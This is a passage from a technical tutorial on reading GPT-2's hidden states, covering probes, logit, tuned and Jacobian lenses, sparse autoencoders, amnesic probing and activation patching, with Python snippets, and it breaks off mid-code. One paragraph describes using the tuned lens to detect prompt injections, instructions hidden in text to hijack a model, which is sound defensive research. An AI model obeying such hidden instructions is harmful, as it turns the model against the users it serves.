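A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the total. Assigning a probability of 0.5 to the correct label adds one bit, and assigning 0.01 adds 6.6 bits. If the property is easy to find in the states, the probe becomes accurate after a few blocks of data and the total stays small. If the probe has to memorise word by word, the early and middle blocks add many bits.

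Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with a large probe. On the embedding layer, accuracy was higher for random control labels (96.3%) than for real parts of speech (93.7%), which should not happen if accuracy measures linguistic information. The description length was 302 kilobits for the control labels and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher for the control labels in eight, while description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

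Another experiment probed for grammatical relations, including "subject of". The probe scored 94.0% on the trained ELMo and 90.3% on a version with trained embeddings but random upper layers. The difference is clearer in bits than in accuracy, at 74 kilobits for the trained model and 106 for the other.

When a label is rare, the baseline should account for its frequency. Sending one of two labels for each of 20,000 words would take 20,000 bits with no knowledge of the labels. Knowing only that 8% of the words are subjects reduces this to about 8,000 bits, so a subject probe has to use fewer than that before its result can be credited to the hidden states. The first block should also be large enough to contain several subjects. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data, which here would be 20 words, with only one or two subjects on average.

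This schedule requires training ten probes per hidden state instead of one. That is still quick with logistic regression, and it's a good way to settle close comparisons between states.

### Whether a probe should be simple

Researchers who prefer linear probes want to find information that is easy to get at. A powerful enough probe can learn any task from states that preserve the input, so its success may show only that the words are still recoverable. Larger probes also have more room to memorise. Li and Subramani found that linear probes were usually more selective than small neural networks, which suggests that the extra accuracy of the networks came partly from memorisation. (Turkish was an exception for several models.)

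Larger probes can be useful because a model may represent something without laying it out along one direction. GPT-2's own MLP steps are nonlinear, so they can use information that a linear probe misses. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo to find the word that each word depends on. A neural network scored 92.3% and a simpler probe scored 89.0%, but the network was also better at fitting random labels.

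Shrinking a neural network probe is a possible compromise. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer of their part-of-speech probe from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy stayed almost unchanged at 97.2%, and selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

In Li and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2, a neural network beat logistic regression by more than four points on part of speech. But the neural network was trained on a learned mixture of all the layers, and logistic regression only on the last. Either the type of probe or the choice of layers could explain the gap, so the result doesn't settle the argument. A fair test would train both probes on the same hidden state.

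A linear probe is the better default because its success is easier to interpret. It means that some direction in the space separates subjects from other words. If the linear probe fails, it is worth trying a small neural network before concluding that the information isn't there.

### Why linear probes work at all

A weighted sum can read a lot from a network even though many of the network's steps are nonlinear. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the architecture makes this necessary. Attention values and the unembedding read the residual stream through linear maps. For such a map to extract the same feature value from many different contexts, w · h must be the same in all of them for some fixed w. A linear probe can use that w too.

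To test the idea, they trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear neural network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. With some random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern even with this network, and the linear probe succeeded. So a nonlinear output network lets a model store answers in a form that linear probes can't decode.

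The theorem assumes that a linear map reads the feature, so we can't use it to predict whether subjecthood is such a feature. Saurez and colleagues also accept that the theorem may not cover information the model uses only to compute its attention patterns. If GPT-2 used subjecthood only for that, or only inside its MLP steps, a linear probe could fail even though the model relied on it.

Their results on GPT-2 small are also weak. They predicted that the vector for a class name, such as "mammal", would point in the same direction as descriptions of its members, and tested this on the outputs of single attention heads. GPT-2's best head classified languages with 88% accuracy but animals with only 25%, compared with 17% for random guessing among six classes. The best head in LLaMA3-8B, a much larger model, reached 84% on animals.

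### When the answer comes later in the sentence

Standard labels are based on the whole sentence. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives the example of "love", which is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". GPT-2 has the context it needs in "greed can blind love", because the verb comes before "love", but in "love is blind" it has to compute the state of "love" before it reaches "is".

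The state of "Love" is therefore identical in "Love is blind" and "Love your neighbour", where it is a verb. A probe must give both the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong. More generally, if 80% of the sentences that begin in a certain way make the current noun a subject, no probe of any size can average more than 80% on that noun:

**best possible accuracy = average over sentence openings of the probability of the most likely label**

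A low score may therefore reflect missing context rather than a poor representation. When a noun comes before its verb, a high score means that GPT-2's hidden state supports a good guess about the noun's role, which isn't quite the same as GPT-2 having determined that role.

Distinguishing subjects from objects is easier for GPT-2 than detecting subjects among all words, because English objects usually follow the verb. This may partly explain why Papadimitriou and colleagues found similar results for GPT-2 and BERT.

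One remedy is to read a later state. GPT-2 has processed both the subject and the verb by the time it reaches " are" in "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", so a probe can take the states of " are" and an earlier noun and predict whether the noun is the verb's subject. Scores should then be reported with the distance between the two words. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that syntax probes on the English Web Treebank become less accurate as words get further apart and structures more deeply nested.

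In "love is blind", BERT's state for "love" can draw on "is blind" and GPT-2's can't, so a higher probe score for BERT doesn't show that it represents grammar better. Cutting off BERT's input after the target word removes this advantage but gives BERT an unfamiliar kind of text. Probing both models at the end of the sentence lets them use the same words without cutting off the input, but this tests whether the models still hold the information there rather than how they represent the original word.

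Differences in how GPT-2 and BERT process sentences are also hard to attribute to a single cause. *Derivational Probing* (2025) found that small and large grammatical structures emerge at about the same depth in GPT-2 small and medium, unlike in BERT. This could be because GPT-2 can't see the words to the right, because it was trained on a different task, or both.

### Garden-path sentences

Left-to-right processing can also be the subject of a study. Jurayj and colleagues, whose distance measures came up earlier, collected 83 garden-path sentences, the kind that mislead the reader at first, in three types:

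| Sentences | Example | What prevents the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | When the dog scratched the vet took off the muzzle. | A comma after "scratched" |
| 20 | The coach discovered the player tried to show off all the time. | "that" after "discovered" |
| 20 | The horses raced past the barn fell into a ditch. | "that were" after "horses" |

The experiment compared GPT-2's hidden states for each sentence with and without the clarifying cue, just before the word that exposes the misreading. As a check, it made the same comparison for unambiguous versions, such as "The horses ridden past the barn", where the cue should make less difference. It also recorded surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability GPT-2 gave to the actual next word.

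On average, all the measures showed that the cue made more difference in the garden-path sentences than in the unambiguous ones, as expected. The hidden states also showed an additional effect in some individual sentences. One begins "The captive walked into the dark cave lit by torches tried to escape". The main surprise is "tried", and just before it, the states with and without the cue were nearly at right angles. But the states also moved apart earlier, at " cave", where the sentence could have continued "lit the torches", a different garden path. The next words, "lit by", ruled out that possibility, and surprisal barely reflected this. Jurayj and colleagues describe the same pattern in two other sentences.

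This is good evidence that the surprisal of one word can miss information, but weaker evidence that hidden states contain more information than next-word probabilities in general. GPT-2 computes all of those probabilities from its final state, so the difference at " cave" may well have been visible in the full list. Comparing the full lists with and without the cue would be a fairer test. Three chosen examples also can't show how often the effect occurs.

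Jurayj and colleagues measured distances instead of training a probe, and noted that their sentences overlap too much to train a model on easily. A linear probe with 769 parameters could have fitted any labels they chose for their 83 sentences.

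## Reading hidden states without labels

A probe can only find a property that the researcher has thought of and labelled. Two other groups of methods need no labels. Lenses use the model's unembedding to convert a hidden state into a list of tokens. Sparse autoencoders split a hidden state into a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

### The logit lens

GPT-2 applies its final LayerNorm and unembedding only after the last block. States at every depth have the same 768 coordinates, so a researcher can apply the same two steps earlier. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, named this the logit lens:

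**logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · LN_f(h))**

Here W_U is the unembedding and LN_f is the final LayerNorm. The result is a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens, computed as if the remaining blocks added nothing. This code applies the lens to the last token of "The keys to the old cabinet", reusing the tokenizer loaded earlier:

```python
from transformers import GPT2LMHeadModel

lm = GPT2LMHeadModel.from_pretrained("openai-community/gpt2").eval()
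inputs = tok("The keys to the old cabinet", return_tensors="pt")
plural, singular = tok.encode(" are")[0], tok.encode(" is")[0]

with torch.no_grad():
    states = lm(**inputs, output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states
    for k, h in enumerate(states):
        x = h[0, -1]
        if k < 12:                     # state 12 is already normalised
            x = lm.transformer.ln_f(x)
        logits = lm.lm_head(x)
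        top = tok.decode([logits.argmax().item()])
        print(k, top, (logits[plural] - logits[singular]).item())
```

The last number in each row is positive if the state favours " are" over " is". This score works like a linear probe for whether the subject is singular or plural, except that its weights come from two rows of the unembedding and need no training. But it can detect the difference only once the model has turned it into a preference between verbs, so a trained probe may find it several blocks earlier.

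nostalgebraist's examples come from GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks. Most of them use the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3:

| End of the text so far | Top guess at an earlier depth | Later top guess | Actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "GPT-3, an aut" | "oreceptor" | "oregressive" | "oregressive" |
| "model with 175" | "million" | a comma | "billion" |
| "Other times, when people say" | something other than "plasma" | "plasma" | "plasma" |

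The last text had already used "when people say plasma" once, so the model only had to copy the word "plasma". Yet "plasma" ranked low through most of the network and reached the top only in the very last layers. In the second row, the lens correctly shows the model's prediction, but that prediction is wrong.

The earliest guesses were sometimes nonsense. Later guesses were generally the right kind of word, such as the right part of speech, and then they improved further. The model's eventual top choice was often near the top of the list by the middle layers.

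nostalgebraist first concluded that GPT-2 discards the input token almost at once, because after one block the lens's probabilities already looked more like the final output than like the input. Two readers suggested measuring the distance from the input as well. That jump turned out to be much smaller, and input tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257. The first "plasma" was especially well preserved, perhaps so that later positions could copy it. So a token can drop off the visible part of the list while the state still contains plenty of information about it.

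The lens would produce gibberish on a model that computed exactly what GPT-2 does but rotated its hidden states between blocks. nostalgebraist's explanation for why it works on GPT-2 is that each block only adds to the running sum, so there is no particular reason for the coordinates to change. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, and other models trained in similar ways don't always follow them.

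### Models on which the logit lens fails

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tested the logit lens on several families. It worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but was unreliable on three others:

- On EleutherAI's GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 blocks, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.
- On BLOOM, a multilingual model, its top guess in more than half the layers was often the input token.
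- It had the same problem on Meta's OPT-125M.

OPT-125M is almost exactly the size of GPT-2 small, so scale alone doesn't explain the failures. A researcher who had tested the lens only on GPT-2 would have had no reason to expect them.

The lens can also be biased when it seems to work. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability it gave each token over a large amount of text and compared this with the average of the model's final probabilities. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by only 0.0068 bits. If a token's probability rises steadily through the layers, the cause may be this bias shrinking rather than anything in the text.

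The reason for both problems is easiest to see from the sum that makes up the final state:

**h(12) = h(k) + everything that blocks k+1 to 12 add**

The logit lens treats the later blocks' contribution as zero. But these blocks may add much the same vector whatever the text, and the model may rely on it. GPT-2 small's later blocks do add a large constant. Adler and colleagues' measurements of the mean state show it lengthening so much that the average vector added by the last six blocks must be at least 325 long. Since the lens still gives sensible guesses on GPT-2, most of that vector probably favours no token in particular. Later blocks can also change which directions represent what, and adding a constant can't fix that.

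### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected for both problems by learning a matrix A_k and an offset b_k for each depth:

**tuned lens_k(h) = softmax(W_U · LN_f(A_k h + b_k))**

The offset approximates the average of what later blocks add, and the matrix maps the directions used at depth k to those used at the end. Training starts with A_k as the identity matrix and b_k at zero, which is the plain logit lens. It then adjusts both, leaving GPT-2 unchanged, to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. Training needs no labels because the target is the model's own output.

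For GPT-2 small, the lens at each depth has 768² + 768 = 590,592 parameters. Learning a separate unembedding instead would take 38.6 million parameters per depth, and the researchers found this slower and often less effective. They trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics cards. They released trained lenses for the most common models.

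The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens in every model family tested, including GPT-2. It also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. When researchers erased directions from the hidden states of Pythia 410M, the directions that most affected the lens's output also tended to be the ones that most affected the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89). This is stronger evidence than most methods of reading hidden states have, but it doesn't show that the lens's top token describes what the model uses the state for.

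The tuned lens was also used to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack the model. With Pythia 12B, the way the lens's predictions changed from layer to layer identified injections almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. A standard outlier detector that used only the middle layer's raw states did about as well, and the lens clearly beat it on only one task.

### Cheaper lenses

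The matrix A_k grows with the square of the model's width. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduce the cost with a method called OmniLens. It learns only a low-rank correction to the identity:

**A_k = I + (α/r) · B · C**

Here B has 768 rows and r columns, C has r rows and 768 columns, and α is a fixed scale. With r = 64, the two matrices together contain 98,304 numbers, 16.7% of the 589,824 in a full matrix. After 1,000 training steps on GPT-2 small, the average KL divergence from the model's output was 0.600, compared with 0.543 for full matrices. Doubling the rank to 128 lowered it to 0.574.

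Compressing an ordinary tuned lens after training doesn't work as well. Cutting a trained full matrix down to rank 64 raised the last layer's KL divergence by 54%, while training at rank 64 from the start raised it by at most 7%. Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude that the restricted training finds a different solution of similar quality.

Most of the memory goes into scoring the whole vocabulary at every position, which a smaller matrix does nothing about. Scoring only the 256 tokens that the model itself considers most likely cut peak memory on GPT-2 small from 16.3 to 4.7 GB. The cost of doing this falls mainly on the early layers, as the results for slightly larger budgets show:

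| Tokens scored per position | Peak memory | KL, last layer | KL, first four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,257 | 16.3 GB | 0.043 | 1.019 |
| The 512 most likely | 4.8 GB | 0.050 | 1.631 |
| The 256 most likely and 256 sampled from the rest | 8.2 GB | 0.067 | 1.062 |

Combining these techniques let the team train 482 lenses for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, six in each of its 80 layers plus two more. Together, these have less than a tenth of the parameters that ordinary tuned lenses at every layer would have. Someone who studies only GPT-2 small has little need for these techniques, since all 12 full matrices contain only 7 million numbers in total. But GPT-2 small was small enough for the team to train the full version as well and measure how much worse the shortcuts performed.

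The denser coverage also revealed a reason to interpret lenses cautiously. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the team ranked types of component by how much toxic language the lenses found in them, and by how much toxicity fell when the team edited each type. The two rankings were negatively correlated (−0.43).

### Predicting the output and describing the state

A lens that predicts the final output well may be a poor guide to what the model is computing at a given depth. Suppose the answer to a question is "red", and the model must first identify Mars. An early state might contain only weak hints that the answer is a colour, perhaps a common one. A tuned lens can learn to turn those hints into "red", because it is trained to predict the final output from whatever evidence the state contains. The researcher then sees "red" at a depth where the model may still be identifying the planet.

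*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares three lenses on a question put to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network, while the paper's alternative, the Jacobian lens, gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but it produced fragments such as "vah" in the first 58% of the network.

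A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final state per small change in one coordinate of an earlier state. The lens averages these matrices over many texts:

**J_k = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_k(t) over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t**

**Jacobian lens_k(h) = softmax(W_U · LN_f(J_k h))**

If later blocks usually move the concept "Mars" from one direction to another, J_k includes that move. It also includes effects on later tokens, so a concept can score highly when the model may mention it several words later. J_k requires no training. The team used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each and found that even ten texts were enough to outperform the other two lenses.

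The comparison used six sets of prompts in which the model must compute a known concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. The Jacobian lens ranked that concept highest on all six sets, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two of them. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on two sets. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's actual next token at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network.

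One of their measurements shows a problem that could affect tuned lenses generally. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the learned matrix was practically the identity, and the lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the offset b_k. The offset is the same for every input, so the lens was mostly giving a good average prediction. This is worth checking in GPT-2 by training a lens with only the offset and measuring how much worse it does than the full lens.

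The Jacobian lens has weaknesses of its own. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average of Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. Suppose a nudge in direction v pushes the output towards a token in half of all contexts and away from it, equally strongly, in the other half. The model clearly uses v, but the average effect is zero and the lens misses it. They show that the strength with which the lens picks up a direction is a product:

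**‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_lag(v) · ρ_context(v)**

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later positions and across contexts (in the example, ρ_context is 0). The lens therefore favours properties such as a document's topic over those that change from word to word, such as part of speech, so it may be a poor choice for many questions about grammar.

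The lens also leaves out most of the state. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues approximated each state with up to about 25 of the lens's token directions and never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction can be prominent in the lens and still explain almost none of the variance, so the small share doesn't count against the method, but a list of tokens is still far from a full description of the state. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, describes the lens as limited but useful, mainly as a source of hypotheses about odd behaviour.

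Evidence for the Jacobian lens comes from much larger models than GPT-2. The lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the Claude models, which would correspond to about states 0 to 4 in GPT-2 small. A variant called the R-Lens computes the slopes differently and, according to *U-Space* (2026), reads earlier layers more cleanly. Computing J_k for GPT-2 small takes 768 backward passes per text, one for each output coordinate. This is feasible because the model is small and the passes can run in batches. The end point has to be the raw h(12) or an earlier state, not the normalised state 12.

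For GPT-2, the logit lens is still the best place to start, since it takes a few lines of code and is known to work fairly well on this model. A tuned lens is better for measuring how early the output becomes predictable. For questions about an intermediate step, it's safer to compare the logit and Jacobian lenses.

### Sparse autoencoders

Lenses can only describe a state with tokens from the vocabulary, but many properties, such as being inside a quotation, have no token. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a list of directions from the states.

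The idea assumes that GPT-2 small represents many more properties than its hidden states have dimensions. The states have 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another, but the model may represent more properties by letting their directions overlap. This causes little confusion if only a few properties are present at a time. Each state would then be a sum of a few directions from a long list, and the task is to recover the list.

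Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. For a hidden state x:

**encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)**

**decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre**

**loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z)**

The encoder produces one number for each feature, or dictionary entry, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its number and adds up the results. The first part of the loss penalises bad reconstructions, and the second penalises using many features.

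For example, take a two-number state (3, 4) and a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The state equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is 7λ with two features and 5λ with one, so training favours the single feature. That would be the wrong answer if the model stored two separate properties here, but the loss doesn't depend on what the model does with the state.

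The penalty also shrinks every activation towards zero, including the useful ones. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this with an encoder called TopK, which keeps the k largest values, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. On GPT-2 small, it reconstructed states better than the standard form with the same number of active features.

### Published sets for GPT-2 small

Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, trained one autoencoder for the input of each block, which means states 0 to 11. Each has 24,576 features, 32 for every dimension, and learned from 300 million tokens of OpenWebText. Training one took about three hours. To test them, Bloom replaced the model's states at one depth with the reconstructions and measured the loss on next tokens:

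| State | Variance explained | Features active per token | Loss with reconstructed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 12 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 26 | 3.48 |
| 6 | 93.9% | 50 | 3.44 |
| 8 | 92.6% | 65 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.1% | 54 | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.3% | 59 | 3.57 |
| Original model | | | 3.3 |

An increase in loss from 3.3 to 3.45 means that the model gives the correct next token about 14% less probability on average. (This is a geometric average, and the 3.3 is rounded.)

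Variance explained is a poor guide to this damage. The autoencoder for state 3 explains more variance than the one for state 8 but harms predictions slightly more. One reason for caution is that an autoencoder can explain much of the variance by reconstructing GPT-2's few oversized dimensions well.

OpenAI released its sets for GPT-2 small in June 2024. They cover "layer 8", which Gao and colleagues describe as three-quarters of the way through the network. That description fits state 9, whereas Bloom's layer 8 is state 8. OpenAI also preprocessed the states by subtracting from each vector the mean of its 768 numbers, then scaling the vector to length 1. Bloom's configuration on Neuronpedia specifies a TransformerLens hook, so Bloom probably trained on centred states too. Feeding raw states from the Transformers library into either set may therefore give wrong features without any error message.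 A simple safeguard is to check that reconstruction quality is close to the published figures.

Neuronpedia also hosts sets for GPT-2 small's attention outputs and a set from Apollo Research. It lists no new sparse autoencoders for the model after July 2024, but in November 2026 it added ICA Lens, a set of directions from another research group.

### How good is a good reconstruction?

Many papers report the share of the loss that an autoencoder recovers, on a scale where 0% means replacing the state with zeros and 100% means leaving it unchanged. Zeroing the whole residual stream ruins a model's predictions, so even a crude reconstruction gets a high score.

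A high percentage of recovered loss can be misleading. OpenAI's largest autoencoder, which has 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4's hidden states from 40 billion tokens, recovers 98.2% of the loss. But when its reconstructions replaced the original states, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. Gao and colleagues prefer the second figure, which shows how much of the model's ability the features miss.

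A larger dictionary improves reconstruction, but no size gives an obviously complete list of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares eight autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. As the dictionary grows, the share of loss recovered rises from about 90% to 97% or 98%, while the number of active features stays near 40. A feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, so the researcher's choice of size partly determines how many features are found and how specific they are.

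### Giving features names

An autoencoder's features come without names, so researchers usually interpret one by searching a large collection of text for the passages where it is most active and describing what those passages have in common. Bloom's examples include a feature for state 2 that raises the scores of US presidents' first names, one for state 5 that is active in thanks and apologies, and one for state 10 related to violence and conflict.

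A description based on a feature's strongest examples can be too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated scoring method scored the description "stop" highly because it covered all the active cases, although the feature is inactive for most other uses of the word. A fair test also needs passages that fit the description, to check whether the feature is inactive on any of them.

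The search is also limited to what the collection contains. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write text that activates a given direction in the original model. Eight such texts were enough to activate 89% of the autoencoder features they tested. But another model described the features better when given passages from ordinary text than when given the generated texts. This may be because the strongest examples of a feature aren't typical ones.

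### Comparison with linear probes

Sparse autoencoders would be valuable if their features matched properties people care about. Gao and colleagues tested this with 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, including sentiment and language identification. For each task, they found the single feature that best predicted the answer. On GPT-2 small, these features predicted the answers substantially better than the best single coordinates of the residual stream.

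That is a weak test, because a linear probe can combine all 768 coordinates. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a harder one in 2025 and, according to Saurez and colleagues, found that autoencoder features don't consistently outperform simple linear baselines on probing tasks. This was disappointing because a good dictionary should help, especially when labels are scarce. If one feature already represented the property, a researcher would need only a few labeled examples to find it, whereas a probe has 769 parameters to fit.

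The main reply is that probing is the wrong test. If you have labels, you already know what you are looking for, whereas an autoencoder is meant to help you find properties you hadn't thought of. Saurez and colleagues offer some support for this. They found that autoencoders trained without class labels still learned features that lined up with the directions of the class names. The autoencoders' dictionaries therefore evidently contain meaningful directions, even if a probe finds the same ones more easily when labels are available.

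Another reply is that a negative result applies only to the autoencoders tested, and better training might change it. That is possible, since TopK autoencoders did improve on the older form, but the argument is hard to refute because there will always be a newer method to try. Anyone who has labels should still train the linear probe first and use an autoencoder only if it adds something.

Researchers can also use an autoencoder to find candidate features for later testing. To look for features that track whether a subject is singular or plural, a researcher could run pairs such as "The keys to the old cabinet" and "The key to the old cabinet", list the features active at " cabinet", and see which ones differ. Only about 65 features are active per token at state 8, so the lists are short enough to read. But with a dictionary of 24,576 features, chance matches are likely. If all the activations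 were random numbers, about 53 features would perfectly separate six plural phrases from six singular ones. Most real activations are zero, which lowers that figure, but a candidate feature should still separate a new set of phrases, with different nouns, before anyone names it.

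## Testing whether GPT-2 uses what a probe finds

Suppose a linear probe can predict from GPT-2's hidden state at " cabinet" whether the phrase was "The keys to the old cabinet" or "The key to the old cabinet". The property is decodable, but later blocks may not use the direction that the probe reads. That direction could be a by-product of some other computation, or the model could store the same information elsewhere and use only that copy. A probe only reads the hidden state, so it can't show whether later blocks use the direction. An intervention can test this. The researcher edits the hidden state along that direction, runs the remaining blocks on the edited state, and checks whether " are" becomes less likely relative to " is".

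### Removing the probe's direction

The simplest edit deletes the part of the state that lies along the probe's weight vector w. With ŵ as w scaled to length 1:

**h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ**

If ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), then h · ŵ = 3 and h′ = (3.2, −2.4), which is perpendicular to ŵ. After this edit, the probe gives the same output for every phrase.

The earlier probe was trained on standardised states, so its weights don't apply directly to the raw ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) corrects this by dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation. Without this correction, the edit removes a different direction from the one the probe was scored on. This matters in GPT-2 because a few coordinates vary far more than the rest.

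Zero is also an arbitrary target. GPT-2's states have a large average, so an ordinary state may never be near zero along w. A gentler version moves each state to the probe's decision boundary, where the probe is undecided:

**h′ = h − ((w · h + b) / ‖w‖²) w**

Subtracting twice as much reverses the sign of the probe's score, so the probe scores a plural subject as equally singular. Either edit should cover every token in the phrase, because otherwise later attention heads can still read the grammatical number from " keys".

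Any edit may do some damage, so the test compares editing the probe's direction with editing random directions. An ordinary random direction is too easy a control if the probe's direction has unusually high variance. *Refit the Probe* therefore draws 200 random directions whose variance across states is within 20% of that of the probe's direction, and requires editing the probe's direction to do more damage than editing any of the 200.

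Models depend on some directions more than others. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) removed a single sentiment direction from a model classifying film reviews, and the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Nearly half of that loss came from removing the direction at commas alone, where the model had apparently stored a summary of the preceding clause. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a truth probe's direction flipped 18.1% of a model's answers, compared with 0.7% for random sparse-autoencoder features, so the model used the direction, though most of its answers didn't depend on it.

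Removing a probe's direction can even have less effect than removing a random one. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) removed a preference direction from Gemma-3-27B, and 98–99% of the model's choices stayed the same. Removing random directions changed more of them, in some cases a quarter. The paper attributes this to the many other directions that support the choice, some of which a random edit can disturb. Random directions may also overlap with the model's oversized dimensions, which is another reason to match the variance.

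If removing one direction from GPT-2's hidden states doesn't change its predictions, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property. A new probe trained on the edited states may still detect the property, and later blocks could too.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, kept removing directions until no linear probe worked:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
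2. Project out the directions it uses.
3. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label.
4. Return the cleaned states to the model and measure how well it predicts words.

They ran this on BERT's last layer, which also has 768 dimensions. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at 94%.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before (majority baseline) | Word accuracy after | After removing as many random directions |
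|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76% (11%) | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 90% (13%) | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92% (32%) | 62% | 90% |
| Named entity | 133 | 94% (86%) | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% (59%) | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83% (59%) | 94% | 94% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can decode but BERT does not use, at least at this depth. Elazar and colleagues think BERT may have used them in earlier layers.

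The first row is weak evidence, because removing 738 of 768 dimensions badly damages the model whichever dimensions are removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments, and in two of them random removal did more damage than targeted removal. The paper also tested two methods that need only one direction per class. Mean projection removes the difference between a class's average state and the average of the rest, while LEACE is proven to remove all linear information about the property. For the 45 parts of speech, mean projection cut word accuracy from 94% to 65%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94%. This suggests that BERT does use part of speech, but that the original figure of 12% greatly overstated how much.

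Elazar and colleagues' other control gives the model back the correct labels for the removed property and retrains its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss came from removing that property. Accuracy recovered almost fully with both newer methods.

For singular and plural subjects in GPT-2, mean projection removes a single direction, the difference between the average hidden state for singular subjects and the average for plural subjects. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues warn that outliers can distort these averages, so the averages have to exclude GPT-2's first-position states, which are outliers.

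Switching a property's value may work better than erasing the property. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) tested this on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". Separate probes checked whether each edit had changed the subject's grammatical number without changing that of "keys". At every layer, edits that replaced singular with plural were more reliable than edits that erased number, but no method was reliable at all layers. These studies all used BERT, so anyone applying the methods to GPT-2 should repeat the checks.

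### Activation patching

Activation patching takes hidden states that the model produced for one sentence and inserts them while the model processes another. It needs no probe, and every inserted vector is one that the model produced itself.

The usual example is the indirect-object task. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 should predict " Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted sentence with the same number of tokens, for which the answer is " John". The score is the logit difference:

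**logit(" Mary") − logit(" John")**

The logit difference between the two names equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it stays the same when both logits rise or fall by the same amount. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this metric partly because it can detect components that make the right answer less likely.

This code inserts each clean state into the corrupted run, one depth and one token at a time, using the model and tokenizer loaded earlier:

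```python
text = "When John and Mary went to the store, {} gave a drink to"
clean = tok(text.format("John"), return_tensors="pt")
corrupt = tok(text.format("Mary"), return_tensors="pt")
mary, john = tok.encode(" Mary")[0], tok.encode(" John")[0]

def score(out):
    return (out.logits[0, -1, mary] - out.logits[0, -1, john]).item()

with torch.no_grad():
    source = lm(**clean, output_hidden_states=True)
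    low, high = score(lm(**corrupt)), score(source)
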